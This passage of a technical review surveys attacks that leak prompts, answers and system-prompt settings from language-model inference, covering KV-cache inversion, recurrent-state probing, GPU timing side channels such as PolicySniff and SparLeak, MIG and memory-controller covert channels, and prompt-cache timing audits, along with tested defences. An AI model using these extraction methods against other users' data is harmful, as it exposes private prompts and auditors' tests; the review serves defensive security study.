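The KV cache is probably the most exposed intermediate data on a GPU, because serving software deliberately keeps it and sometimes moves it to other machines. A layer produces each token's keys and values by multiplying the activations it receives by fixed weight matrices. In *Shadow in the Cache*, a paper for a 2026 security conference, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a prompt they could recover from the cached keys and values.

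The researchers assumed that the attacker operates the service and has the unencrypted cache and the model's weights. Their main concern was a service that processes prompts inside a trusted execution environment but stores the cache outside it for speed. They used 1,000 real conversations from a public collection and seven models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They scored similarity of meaning from 0 to 1, and unrelated text scored below about 0.1.

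The simplest approach was to reverse the multiplication that turns activations into keys and values. This recovered the prompt almost perfectly from the first layer of an older model, Llama 7B. It failed in deeper layers, where the activations already mix information from many tokens, and in most of the newer models, whose keys and values are too short to determine the activations by algebra alone.

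A more general approach used the weights to calculate what the cache would contain for candidate tokens and looked for the closest match. When the researchers had also studied how such matches behave in the particular model, they could recover nearly all of the text from one layer's part of the cache. For the 1,000-token prompt on Llama 3.1 70B, that part is about 4 MB of the 0.33 GB, although the study did not test a model of that size.

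The results depended on having the right weights. These are the scores for the improved matching approach:

| Model under attack | Weights the attacker had | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | the same model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | the same model | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| A version of Llama 3.1 8B with further training | the original Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
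| Llama 2 7B | Llama 7B, trained separately | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Luo and colleagues call the attack on the further-trained model highly effective, which is fair for the first layer, but the middle layer's score is poor. The last row is encouraging for confidential models, because an outsider who has a leaked cache but only an unrelated model learns nothing by this method. Keeping the weights secret is weaker protection against fellow users of a service with white-box access, because the service computes activations for any text a user supplies.

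The team also had the model continue from a stolen cache and asked it to repeat what came before. This method had an average score of 0.58. It was much less accurate than matching, but accurate enough to reveal the gist of many conversations. It worked for the same reason that the model in the llama.cpp test repeated another client's secret.

### Disguising the cache

Luo and colleagues propose a defence called KV-Cloak, which scrambles the cache before storing it. It works on blocks of tokens. If K is the table of keys for one block, the stored version is

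K′ = S P (K + A) M.

Here A is a secret table of numbers added to the keys, P puts the tokens of the block in a new random order each time, and S and M are secret matrices that mix the rows and columns. The server stores the secrets and can reverse the scrambling. The order of the tokens within the block doesn't affect the model's output, because the keys carry information about position.

With KV-Cloak in place, all the recovery methods scored below 0.1, about what random text would score when compared with the prompt. The models' exam scores stayed the same. The scrambling took 15 milliseconds per gigabyte, so the example prompt's 0.33 GB would need about 5 milliseconds. Adding random noise worked much worse. Noise strong enough to reduce Llama 3.1 8B's score on the MMLU exam from 67% to 28% still left most prompts recoverable in tests on a smaller model.

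KV-Cloak is new, and its safety margin looks thin at the smallest setting, blocks of 16 tokens. Finding the secrets at that setting takes on the order of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations by the paper's formula, which is only a rough guide. A large computing cluster could manage that. Blocks of 32 tokens would take about 10⁴¹ operations, far too many to be feasible. Ordinary encryption has a much longer record of resisting attack. The team considers it too slow because it took 3 seconds per gigabyte in their test, but they did not use a version optimised for GPUs. OpenAI says it may store cached keys and values in encrypted form, so encryption seems practical in at least some commercial systems.

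None of this protects the activations that a researcher asks to save. The researcher needs the actual values for analysis, so at some point they must be readable on a storage server or a laptop.

### Models that compress their history

Some newer models keep keys and values in only some of their layers. The other layers have a recurrent state, a fixed number of values that the model updates with every token. Individual facts may still be recoverable from this state, even though each value mixes contributions from many tokens. Because of this mixing, an operator cannot delete a single sentence from the state.

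In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (November 2026), Fu, Liu and colleagues tested what private information remains in a model's recurrent state. They gave Qwen3.5-2B made-up personal histories, each containing a private condition and a secret word, with four possible values for each. They trained simple classifiers on the states from 384 of these fictional people and tested them on 128 others. The classifiers received only 8,192 of each state's 4.7 million values, each reduced to a whole number from 0 to 8.

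Even so, the classifiers identified the condition for 84% of people in one run and 89% in another, where guessing would give 25%. They were less accurate on the secret word, at 43% and 34%. On a smaller model, Granite-4.0-H-350M, they always identified which of four instructions the model was following. In another test, they estimated the ages of 300 fictional authors from the states their comments produced, with an average error of 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 for always guessing the typical age.

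After 24 further turns of harmless conversation, a classifier trained on the original states still identified the condition for 42% of people, compared with 21% in matching conversations that had never contained it.

These tests picked an answer from a short list and did not recover any text. The attacker has to know what to look for and have labelled examples to learn from. This could still be a serious leak for a researcher, because an attacker could find out whether an audit was about biological weapons or tax advice without seeing the exact questions. The software tests also assumed direct access to part of the state, which another user would have only if the service stored or moved it carelessly. A separate experiment estimated age from a GPU's power use, without reading the state.

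Fu and colleagues recommend that services protect a recurrent state as strictly as the prompt that produced it, and clear or recompute the state when a session ends. They did not test how well these measures work.

### Should activations be handled as if they were text?

Nikolaou and colleagues call activations "the prompt in disguise" and argue that the same data-protection duties should apply to both. The evidence supports this for a full set of activations from a model with public weights. Anyone can download the weights, the recovery methods are public, and those methods made few or no mistakes in the tests. Most models that NDIF hosts have public weights.

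Researchers can easily overlook that saved activations may reveal the original text, because the two kinds of file look different. A researcher might keep the text in an encrypted folder and leave the much larger activation files on a shared disk for months. If the prompts are unpublished test questions, both need the same access rules and deletion date. An agreement that a host will delete an auditor's prompts should also name activations, KV caches and recurrent states, and specify what happens to copies in main memory.

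If a researcher keeps only one score per prompt, or an average over thousands of prompts, the theorem no longer applies and recovering the text is probably impossible. Such results may still reveal what the researcher was studying, but they don't need the same protection as the prompts. Doing more of the analysis on the server and saving less is therefore a useful precaution, provided the server erases its working copies.

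Activations are harder for an outsider to turn into text when the model is confidential. They still deserve more protection than text, because they can also help someone reconstruct the model.

### Making stolen weights harder to use

Unlike activations, weights need no decoding, but an attacker has to copy a great deal of data and put it in order. Serving software makes the ordering easy because it stores weights in large continuous blocks and reads them in a regular sequence. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) proposes software that breaks up this pattern by shuffling the weights and scattering them across the GPU's physical memory. The software also limits how quickly data can leave over the connection to the main processor. The serving program keeps a map of the weights, so Llama and Qwen models still ran at nearly their normal speed in the paper's tests.

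Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM to protect against attackers who get raw memory from outside the serving software, for example through another machine on the network, another GPU on the same high-speed connection or a device plugged into the server. It does not protect against someone who controls the operating system or can read the map. The weights remain unencrypted in memory, and the team describes the aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy". A developer might use CloakLM as extra protection for a confidential model on rented GPUs. It would not hide an auditor's questions, because it rearranges the weights and not the data that prompts produce.

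## Experiments with another user on the same machine

Even a user who finds no leftover data on a shared machine can measure how long their own program takes. Several teams have tested how much this timing reveals about a model that someone else is running. The researchers acted as both users. The "observer" runs the timing program and sees none of the other user's data.

### Why delays carry information

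An observer can learn about an input from timing only if the input changes the work the machine does. That work must also use something the observer's program needs, such as the GPU's time, its caches (small, fast stores for recently used data) or the connection to the server's main memory.

An ordinary language model reveals little about a prompt besides its length. It uses all its weights for every token and attends to every earlier token, so two prompts of the same length need about the same amount of work. Many newer models save time by skipping some of this work. A mixture of experts sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, or experts. Sparse attention uses only the earlier tokens that seem relevant. In both cases the text determines which work the model skips, so these designs can reveal more than the prompt's length.

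### Taking turns on one GPU

Time-slicing doesn't hide when each program runs. A program with little to do ends its turn early, so the delay between an observer's own turns shows how much work the other program had.

In *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, a 2026 security conference paper, Kim, Lim and colleagues used this to identify which of 20 image-recognition models another user was training. Their average F1 score was 94.40% across three generations of NVIDIA GPUs. F1 accounts for both missed and false identifications, and a perfect score is 100%. Training the models on different images barely changed the score, so the observer did not need to know the training data.

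Other programs on the GPU made the attack less reliable. With a constant number running in the background, the score was 85.87%. When the amount of background work differed greatly between the observer's preparation and the attack, the score fell to about 50% in the worst case, still roughly ten times what guessing among 20 models would achieve.

Dividing up the GPU's caches would not stop this attack, because it does not depend on any particular cache. Kim and colleagues instead suggest giving every program turns of exactly the same length. When they reported the problem to NVIDIA, the company replied that such leaks are hard to remove without a large loss of speed. For very private work, it recommended MIG or confidential computing, NVIDIA's version of a trusted execution environment. A researcher with secret test questions should probably take that advice and avoid time-slicing with strangers.

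### PolicySniff: inferring a hidden instruction

A study from November 2026 used the same kind of timing to look for a single instruction in a system prompt, a much subtler target. The study concerns AI agents, models that can take actions such as deleting files or sending messages. An operator can instruct an agent to ask a person before doing anything consequential, or to go ahead without asking. Operators may want to keep this setting private, because an attacker would prefer to target agents that don't ask.

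*PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an observer could infer which of two system prompts an agent had without seeing any of its prompts or answers. The agent ran on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights. One system prompt put asking before acting, the other put acting before asking, and both had the same number of tokens.

The instruction was already in the KV cache when timing began, and the task that followed was identical under both settings. The observer could therefore time only the instruction's effect on how the model processed the task, not the processing of the instruction itself. Each token of the task draws on the instruction's cached keys and values, which slightly changes the activations, so tokens are routed to somewhat different experts. The test software ran each selected expert separately, and the total time depended on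 which experts were selected. In the first trial, requests under the cautious setting finished about 83 milliseconds sooner on average. For all 24 tasks, the setting that used more distinct experts also took longer.

The main trial used one A100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, and 120 scenarios covering six kinds of action, such as deleting data or changing permissions. Each scenario had five versions, which differed in whether the agent had authorisation. The researchers fixed their analysis in advance and recorded their predictions before looking at the correct answers. Their main measure was how accurately they could identify the setting when nobody had approved the action. They were right in 226 of 240 cases, where guessing would give about 120. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two settings, was 94.17%.

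The two settings often lead to the same decision. For example, the agent may ask for approval under either setting if the user has withdrawn permission. The decision reveals nothing about the setting on these tasks, but the attack still identified it from timing 88.82% of the time, compared with 91.98% on tasks where the decisions differed.

### How much the observer had to know

These results depended on a lot of prior knowledge. The observer had the model and both candidate instructions, and knew which tasks the agent would perform. Before the attack, the observer had also run every task under both settings on the same GPU for comparison. Fu and colleagues assumed that the observer knew the order of the requests and which ones belonged together. The agent handled one request at a time, and no third user was active on the same part of the GPU.

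An observer who did not know an auditor's test questions could not have made these comparisons. The attack matters more for an auditor who uses public questions but keeps the conditions secret, such as whether the system prompt states that the model is being tested. Even then, the experiment only shows that an observer can distinguish between two known possibilities, not that they can recover an unknown instruction.

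The attack also slowed the agent, raising its median response time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds. The median rose to 11.8 seconds when the researchers took measurements continuously. It was only 3.8 seconds when they took them less often, but accuracy fell to 62.5%. A threefold slowdown is easy to notice, although users of a shared GPU might assume that someone else is running a large job.

Two controls tested how close the observer had to be. A timing program on the other GPU in the same server detected no activity. Even with the true start times of the requests, which a real observer would not have, it was right in 21 of 48 cases, no better than guessing. In two of the three trials, the agent and the observer shared one MIG instance, while another timing program ran in a sibling instance on the same GPU. That program found no usable activity either.

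### Defences against PolicySniff

Judging by the controls, the simplest defence is to keep untrusted programs off the GPU or MIG instance that runs the agent. Fu and colleagues also looked at three ways to make the agent's work less revealing.

The first is to use software that combines the experts' work. When the researchers examined vLLM, it launched the same sequence of 216 GPU programs at each of 360 steps of writing an answer. This is encouraging because vLLM is common in real services, but the attack measures the earlier stage, when the model reads the task. The researchers did not repeat the attack against vLLM, so its safety is only a reasonable guess.

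Padding adds dummy work so that every input produces the same amount of activity. The team tested this on a separate circuit board that replayed a summary of the model's expert choices. Padding reduced their accuracy in identifying the setting almost to chance, but more than doubled the board's active computing time.

The third approach removes the secret from the model. The model always proposes an action, and a separate program then applies the approval rule. In a test, the observer's accuracy fell from 95.83% to 37.50%, counting cases without a prediction as errors, and all 48 final decisions were still correct. However, the program received a trusted label for each action and its authorisation. A general-purpose computer agent has no such labels, and working out what an action means may be the hardest part of applying the rule.

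### SparLeak: reading sparse attention

With sparse attention, the pattern of skipped work can reveal much more than one setting. In *SPARLEAK* (September 2026), Chen, Du and colleagues ran a language model and a timing program on the same unpartitioned 48 GB NVIDIA L20 GPU.

Sparse attention fetches only the blocks of the KV cache that contain relevant tokens. Fetching them displaces other data from the GPU's caches, which the observer's program can detect as delays in reading its own data. The pattern of delays differs between a question about asthma and one about obesity, even when the rest of the prompt is the same, because the model attends to different parts of its instructions.

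Chen and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on medical, financial and legal questions. On average, they correctly inferred an attribute of the question, such as the user's illness or the area of law, 90.9% of the time. They picked the right illness from 60 possibilities between 80% and 99% of the time, depending on the model and the type of sparse attention. They also reconstructed the models' answers with 87.3% of tokens correct, so a reader could follow most of a reconstructed answer.

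These results are much more worrying than a choice between two settings, but they require the service to use a fixed, public system prompt and the location of its cached keys and values to stay stable between requests. A service that reuses cached prompts may well meet both conditions. The observer also has to train a classifier on thousands of examples, which took about an hour of computing to generate for the attributes and 13 to 20 hours for the answers.

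The reconstruction could use only tokens from a list that the team had made in advance from similar material, so an unusual name or chemical term might be missing. The attack also did not recover the wording of the question. It would therefore be more likely to expose the subject of an auditor's test and the model's answer than the exact test question. If the answer repeats the question, though, the attack could expose that too.

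Keeping the model's weights secret would not have helped much. An observer who could submit questions to the service and time them on the same GPU had success rates at most about 1.5 percentage points lower than one with a copy of the model. This matters for confidential models because their developers might assume that an outsider has nothing to train on.

The attack was also harder to notice than PolicySniff. It slowed prompt processing by 1 to 3% and answer generation by 4 to 6%, which a user would be unlikely to notice.

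Chen and colleagues tried to disguise the pattern by replacing some of the tokens the model had selected with random ones. Replacing 30% of them reduced the attack's overall success on Llama 3 8B from 90% to 73%. But the quality of the answers, measured by their overlap with reference texts, dropped to a third of its previous level, which few operators would accept. The researchers expect that separating users or dividing the caches between them would work better, but they did not test this. Turning sparse attention off should also remove this particular pattern, but it would make answers to long prompts slower.

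### What MIG does and does not separate

PolicySniff's sibling-instance control suggests that MIG is a good solution, but it tested only one kind of timing on one GPU generation. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues), another paper for a 2026 security conference, found a leak between MIG instances on the newer H100 and H200.

The researchers confirmed that ordinary reads and writes in one instance do not push data out of another instance's part of the GPU's largest cache. However, GPUs also have operations that keep memory accesses in the right order, and these affect the whole cache. On the H100 and H200, starting a new GPU program triggers one of these operations. A language model starts thousands of small programs for each answer, and an observer in another instance can detect the timing pattern of these starts.

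Gu and colleagues used this rhythm to identify which of 20 language models was running, with an F1 score of 94.28%. They also estimated the length of answers from GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small model, and got the exact number of tokens right 97.4% of the time for answers of 30 to 100 tokens. They did not recover any text, but the lengths of a prompt and its answer can suggest the kind of task, since a summary usually has a long input and a short output.

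The same attack failed on the older A100 and A30 because starting a GPU program does not trigger the operation on them. This is consistent with the lack of activity in PolicySniff's control on an A100. Because of this difference in hardware, the control is weak evidence about an H100, where a different kind of timing does cross the boundary.

Covert channels are harder to block than side channels, because the sender can choose whatever activity the receiver detects best. Gu and colleagues sent data between MIG instances on an H100 at up to 1,570 bits per second, and the method also worked on the older GPUs. At the H100's best rate, sending the text of the earlier 1,000-token prompt would take about 20 seconds, and sending the weights of Llama 3.1 70B would take more than 20 years. Fu and colleagues built a different covert channel between two instances on an A100. The sender varied its activity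 and the receiver read the power consumption of the whole board, which MIG does not divide. All 25,920 bits arrived correctly. Denying users access to power readings would presumably block this channel.

Gu and colleagues also review two earlier weaknesses. A 2023 study of A100-generation GPUs found that MIG instances shared a component that translates memory addresses. An observer could use it to identify an image-recognition model, but only while the model was loading, and NVIDIA says it has fixed the problem in the H100 generation. Instances also share the connection to the main processor. An observer can learn about another user's model from traffic on this connection when the model is in training or too large for the GPU's memory, but a language model that fits in memory sends little data over it.

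NVIDIA received the findings in June 2025. It gave the researchers no details of a fix for the H100's generation, but said that stronger isolation in its newer Blackwell GPUs makes the signal harder to detect. MIG is still clearly better than time-slicing. It blocked PolicySniff's timing method, and on the H100 only a model's identity and some lengths leaked across it, not the content of a prompt. Because of these leaks, a host that relies on MIG alone can't guarantee complete separation.

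### From one GPU to another

Giving each user a whole GPU means that users no longer share caches or take turns on the same GPU, but GPUs in one server remain connected. In 2023, Dutta and colleagues showed that a user who could access another GPU's memory could spy on activity in that GPU's cache. The attack required fast links between the GPUs. *NVBleed* (2025) examined the links themselves, which GPUs use to copy data and access each other's memory. The traffic on these links depends on the application and possibly on the data it handles.

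In their November 2026 study, Song and colleagues did not need these links. Their two GPUs shared only the server's main memory and the controller that handles requests to it. When a model on one GPU wrote data to main memory, the other GPU waited slightly longer for its own data. The delay depended mainly on how widely the writes were spread through memory, and less on how much data was written per second.

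When models were too large or too constrained to stay entirely in GPU memory, the researchers timed each burst of activity and used these times to rank answers by length almost perfectly. The Spearman correlation was 0.99, where 1 means the estimated and true rankings are identical. The finding held for several models with up to 14 billion weights.

That figure comes from favourable conditions. The researchers had set the answer lengths themselves, and when a model determined where its answer ended, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.80. They also counted only runs in which they could tell where one request ended and the next began. In tests of the three larger models, they could not do this in three of nine runs. Nor could they separate requests that were simultaneous or one second or less apart. The method usually sorted answers into short, medium and long no better than a simple measure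 of how busy the other GPU was.

Whether the observer could detect refusals depended on the model. Balanced accuracy reached 95.5% on a very small model, but only 65% and 82% in two runs on a model with 14 billion weights, and a third run failed. The method did not work on Mistral 7B, which refused only 2 of 22 requests and gave responses of about the same length whether or not it refused. These attacks also needed other activity to keep the main memory busy, although an observer could create that activity.

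The covert channel was more reliable. In the first test at 20 bits per second, all 512 bits arrived correctly, and in later tests 1 to 2% were wrong. At 100 bits per second, the error rate rose to about 9%. This channel does not depend on what a language model is doing, because the sending program creates its own traffic.

Song and colleagues also tried to detect activity in a more realistic service, which used vLLM and LMCache, a program that stores KV caches in main memory. They tested four workloads, including one with 48 requests running at once, and never did better than chance. The service wrote to main memory in short bursts. In a separate test with artificial traffic, the researchers saw no leak when traffic averaged less than about 2 GB per second. They describe this threshold as indicative because it comes from a single run. The service also ran on a different machine from the one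 with the best attack results. The short bursts are therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the failure.

Servers with two processors usually have separate memory controllers, and placing the two users on different ones almost eliminated the signal. The other user's activity delayed the observer's reads by 336 billionths of a second when they shared a controller, and by 0.3 billionths when they did not. An operator who knows a server's layout could assign GPUs to keep users on separate controllers, though this might reduce speed. The researchers also made the model's program use the same amount of main memory whatever it was doing. The observer could then do no better than guess, but the researchers did not measure the overhead on a real service.

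### The experiments side by side

| Study | What the programs shared | What the observer learned | What the observer had to know | What stopped or weakened the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | One GPU, in turns | Which of 20 image models was training (F1 94.40%) | The candidate models and how each behaves | Changing background work; equal turns proposed |
| Fu and colleagues, PolicySniff | One A100, or one MIG instance on it | Which of two approval settings an agent had (94.17%) | Both settings, the exact tasks and the order of requests | Moving to another GPU or MIG instance; applying the rule outside the model |
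| Chen and colleagues, SparLeak | One unpartitioned L20 | Attributes of a question (90.9%) and tokens of the answer (87.3%) | A fixed public system prompt and thousands of examples | Random token choices weakened it but spoiled answers; separation proposed |
| Gu and colleagues | One H100 or H200, in different MIG instances | Which of 20 language models was running (F1 94.28%); answer length (97.4%) | The candidate models and their timing, with one request at a time | Failed on A100 and A30; batches blur the lengths |
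| Song and colleagues | The memory controller of one server | Ranking of answers by length (correlation 0.99); sometimes refusals | Timings from a similar run, and requests with gaps between them | Separate memory controllers; constant memory use; no leak found with bursty traffic |

The percentages don't show which attack is most dangerous, because choosing correctly between two settings is much easier than reconstructing an answer, and each team tested its own models on its own hardware. SparLeak recovered the most sensitive information, but it needed a model that used sparse attention and a GPU that both programs could use freely.

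SparLeak recovered most of the text of private answers from timing inside one GPU. In June 2026 work on protecting stored weights, Jain and colleagues judged that timing attacks on shared connections reveal only coarse properties, such as a model's size or design. That still seems right for the weights, which none of these side channels recovered, but not for timing attacks in general.

### How much of this applies to a busy service?

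All five attacks in the table require the observer to run a program on the same GPU or server as the other user. A customer of an ordinary commercial service can only send requests. This restriction protects against the attacks more reliably than any of the tested disguises. A customer can still time the service's replies, which matters when users share a prompt cache.

Batching also helps, because a busy service may process dozens of requests together, so a delay reflects all of them at once. Gu and colleagues say that an observer of a batch might see the answer lengths but could not match them to prompts. The attack on PolicySniff's agent depended on requests being sent one at a time and on there being no third user. Song and colleagues could not separate overlapping requests, and detected nothing when vLLM handled 48 at a time. SparLeak's published success rates are for individual requests,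 whereas a batch would mix the memory patterns of different users.

These experiments don't prove that batching is safe, because most of the researchers did not try to adapt their attacks to batches. An audit may also send thousands of similar prompts, which would give an observer many chances to average out the noise. Batching can also create its own leak. Fu and colleagues cite work by Yona and colleagues on a type of mixture-of-experts model in which requests in the same batch compete for places with each expert. One user's request can then affect how the model handles another's, and an attacker can exploit this without running a program on the GPU.

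NDIF falls between a commercial service and a shared GPU. Its early design limited users to a fixed list of operations, which gave them little opportunity for precise timing. Users can now send ordinary Python, so the risk depends largely on whether the service blocks access to accurate clocks and direct control of the GPU. None of the five teams tested NDIF.

The results apply most directly to shared machines in a university department or small laboratory. People there run their own programs, often on time-sliced GPUs, and a researcher may send one prompt at a time through an otherwise idle model. Their software is also closer to the test conditions, since PolicySniff's agent ran on Transformers, a library popular with researchers, rather than the faster software that commercial services use. A small group that moves a sensitive experiment from a busy public service to a quiet shared machine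 could therefore make timing attacks easier. To avoid this, it would need to reserve the whole GPU, and preferably the whole server.

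## Measurements of prompt caches in commercial services

Prompt caching speeds up some replies, so customers of a commercial service may be able to learn something about one another by timing them. If a customer sends a long text for the first time and the reply comes unusually fast, someone else has probably sent the same opening recently.

The two texts must match from the first token, because a token's keys and values depend on everything before it. Prompts with different first words share no cached keys and values, even if the rest of the text is identical.

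The privacy risk from a fast reply depends on who shares the cache. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three arrangements. With a cache for each user, people can detect only their own earlier prompts. With a cache for each organization, meaning a group of accounts with common billing, members can detect each other's prompts. With a global cache, any customer can detect any other customer's prompts.

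### A statistical audit of 17 providers

Gu and colleagues (a different team from the one that tested MIG) ran tests to find out which arrangement each company used, since many companies did not disclose it. The researchers controlled both accounts in every test and sent only random letters.

One account sent a text, and the other then sent a text with the same opening but a different ending. The researchers measured how long the first token of the answer to the second text took to arrive. For comparison, they timed completely new texts of the same length. If the accounts do not share a cache, the two sets of times should be similar.

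Here are some invented times for a service with a shared cache:

| Text sent by the second account | Invented response times (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| Completely new | 395, 405, 410, 420, 430, 440, 450, 610 |
| Same opening as the first account's text | 245, 250, 255, 260, 265, 270, 280, 415 |

After 300 milliseconds, seven of the eight replies in the second row had arrived, but none of those in the first. The researchers used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the shares of replies received in each row at any given time. Here that gap is 7/8. If caching made no difference, a gap this large in the expected direction would occur by chance about once in 800 experiments. The individual times are less reliable. The 415-millisecond reply may have come from a server that did not hold the stored text, and a slow network may have delayed the 610-millisecond reply.

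Gu and colleagues set a much stricter standard, requiring a result that would occur by chance less than once in 100 million experiments. Eight timings per group could not meet it, because even a perfect split between the two groups would occur by chance once in 12,870 experiments. The team collected 250 timings per group, in random order so that a busy period would not affect only one group.

Tests in September and October 2024 detected caching at 8 of 17 providers and global cache sharing at 7: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI, the global sharing affected an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared their caches only within an organization, and both companies disclosed this in their documentation.

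The researchers also measured how well a single response time separates the two kinds of request. They used average precision, where guessing scores about 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Most services scored around 0.8. The signal was fairly steady for prompts longer than about 1,000 tokens and disappeared for very short ones.

Gu and colleagues told the affected providers about their findings in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending global cache sharing or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out.

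### What the cache revealed about a model

The audit also showed that OpenAI's embedding model, assuming it is a transformer, is decoder-only, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Gu and colleagues found that the service reused the stored opening of a text when the ending changed. A decoder-only transformer allows this reuse, whereas in an encoder, the other common design for embedding models, every token depends on the whole text, so a new ending changes all the stored numbers.

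This is a small leak, but separating customers' caches would not stop it, because a customer can run the test with their own texts. The developer of a confidential model would have to turn caching off or delay the faster replies.

### When a gateway pools its customers

A gateway is a service that passes requests on to other companies' models. OpenRouter, a popular one, gives its customers access to many providers through one account. It normally forwards their requests under its own credentials, so a provider that keeps one cache per organization may treat all of OpenRouter's customers as a single organization.

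*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested whether accounts shared a prompt cache, using one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. Two accounts that used a provider directly showed no sign of sharing a cache, but two accounts that went through OpenRouter did share one at all three providers. Fireworks had shared its cache globally in the 2024 audit, so its separation between direct accounts had apparently improved.

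The amount of sharing varied between services. At Groq, every cross-account test reported reuse. At Fireworks, response times gave very strong evidence of sharing. At OpenAI, only 4.8% of requests reported reuse. This is well below the 50% that Fahey's rule required for a detection, but the texts were random, so even a few matches are hard to explain without a shared cache.

The sharing disappeared when customers gave OpenRouter their own provider keys. Fahey recommends this setting for private prompts. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code. Fahey sent an invitation but heard nothing more.

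Many providers report how many tokens came from the cache, because those tokens cost less. These counts are often better evidence of cache use than timing. Timing alone would have been misleading in one of Fahey's direct tests at Groq, where requests that used the cache took an average of 0.77 seconds and those that did not took 0.46.

In August 2026, *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai et al., 2026) examined cache sharing between accounts in 28 closed chat models from OpenRouter's rankings of the most used models. Twelve allowed one account to read cache entries created by another on at least one route, and one did not on the route tested. Results for 11 were inconclusive, and the other four were not tested. The twelve models carried 33.7% of the sample's traffic, but not all of those requests were necessarily exposed, because requests for the same model can take different routes.

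The researchers also examined five open-source gateway programs. None gave each customer a separate provider credential by default. With one shared credential, all five let customers read each other's cache entries at both OpenAI and Anthropic. A university that runs such a program for its researchers could easily have the same problem without knowing it.

Opening a separate provider account for every customer is not always possible. According to Sun and colleagues, Anthropic allows an organization at most 100 workspaces, which are its units of separation, and OpenAI creates additional organizations only on request. On OpenAI's service, they instead had the gateway attach a different cache key to each customer's requests. Cache sharing between customers fell from three of three trials to none, and customers could still reuse their own prompts.

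Both papers warned that OpenAI described this key as a way to route requests, not as a security boundary. OpenAI's current documentation says that the key also separates reuse between groups of requests and helps prevent "cache-hit probing", OpenAI's term for sending guesses to see whether they match. This is not a guarantee, but the key gives gateways a practical option.

### From confirming a text to recovering one

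A cache match only confirms text the sender already has. Recovering an unknown prompt requires guessing what comes next, and a single wrong token ends the match. Each guess is also cached, so a later match may come from the guesser's own request. Gu and colleagues could not reliably detect one additional matching token from response times and failed to extract any prompts.

A laboratory study had much more success. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, tried to recover 1,333 prompts of three kinds:

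| Kind of prompt | Number | Fully recovered with no prior knowledge | User's details fully recovered with the template known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | 1,000 | 899 | 997 |
| Role descriptions | 153 | 120 | 151 |
| Templates from a prompt marketplace | 180 | 56 | 170 |

The paper's headline success rates are 95% without prior knowledge and 99% with the template, which is the fixed wording around the details that a user fills in. Both rates include prompts that the researchers recovered only in part. The 95% figure is especially misleading for the marketplace prompts.

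The team tested under favourable conditions, running Llama 2 13B on one A100 GPU with SGLang, an open-source serving program, and all its cache-sharing features turned on. They used the same model to suggest guesses, and only one simulated user was sending prompts. Without prior knowledge, they needed about 1,500 to 4,800 guesses per prompt on average, depending on the kind of prompt.

In a separate test with more users, the recovered text stayed about the same length up to 200 users, who together sent less than one request per second. Beyond 200 users, new prompts pushed old ones out of memory sooner, and the researchers recovered less. Wu and colleagues did not test public cloud services, where a guess may reach a different GPU from the one that holds the prompt.

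Sun and colleagues came closer to real conditions. They used an unmodified commercial gateway to recover a sequence of eight words that they had planted themselves. Each word came from a known list of four, so there were 65,536 possible sequences. The experiment took 258 requests, including controls. Attempts with longer word lists stopped without a complete result, and the researchers found "no stable production setting for general extraction of arbitrary content". Word-by-word recovery from a commercial service is therefore possible in principle, but nobody in these studies did it with an ordinary prompt.

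Some current designs should make guessing a prompt word by word even harder. Anthropic's models and OpenAI's newer ones save and reuse text only up to certain points, such as the end of a message. Someone who guesses the next word correctly but not the rest of the message would see no change.

### What separation costs

Gu and colleagues recommend giving each user a separate cache. They expected this to preserve most of the benefit of caching, because different people rarely send long texts with the same opening. This expectation was reasonable for ordinary chats, but it fits AI agents less well, because they put the same long instructions before every user's request. Sun and colleagues examined 17 public openings from three coding agents and found that each had between 1,559 and 8,794 tokens that a cache could reuse. With separate caches, the service has to process these openings at least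 once for every user.

Losing a shared copy mainly delays a user's first request, since later ones can reuse the user's own copy until it expires. In Fahey's tests at Fireworks with a customer's own key, a cached opening reduced the average wait from 0.33 to 0.28 seconds for prompts of about 4,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude* (2025) gives a reduction of up to 85% for long prompts. Without a shared copy, a user could therefore wait an extra twentieth of a second or several times as long, depending on the prompt and the model. These figures are for single requests and don't include the effect of the extra work on a busy service, which could slow everyone down.

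Sun and colleagues replayed 5,713 requests from real conversations, each placed after public agent instructions, to calculate the monetary cost of separating customers' caches. Complete separation cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much as sharing everything. Sharing only the public instructions cost 1.7 to 2.5% more than sharing everything, and exposed no private text to other customers in the calculation.

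This kind of selective sharing is the better trade-off for agents, but it depends on correct labels. If an operator marked an auditor's instructions as public, they would be exposed to the test that separation is supposed to prevent. Other systems try to recognise sensitive text automatically or track who owns it, but Sun and colleagues point out that these systems protect only what their detectors and rules cover.

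People who run their own vLLM server can use an optional secret value called a salt. vLLM identifies each stored block by a code that it computes from the block's tokens and the previous block's code. The salt goes into the first code, so it changes all the later codes too. The operator has to make sure that every request carries the right salt. The hosted service W&B Inference also offers its customers a salt.

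A provider could also keep one shared cache and delay cached replies until they take as long as uncached ones. Users would lose the speed, but the provider would still save computation. It would also have to hide cached-token counts and discounts, or customers could tell from their bills whether a prompt was already in the cache.

### Current policies

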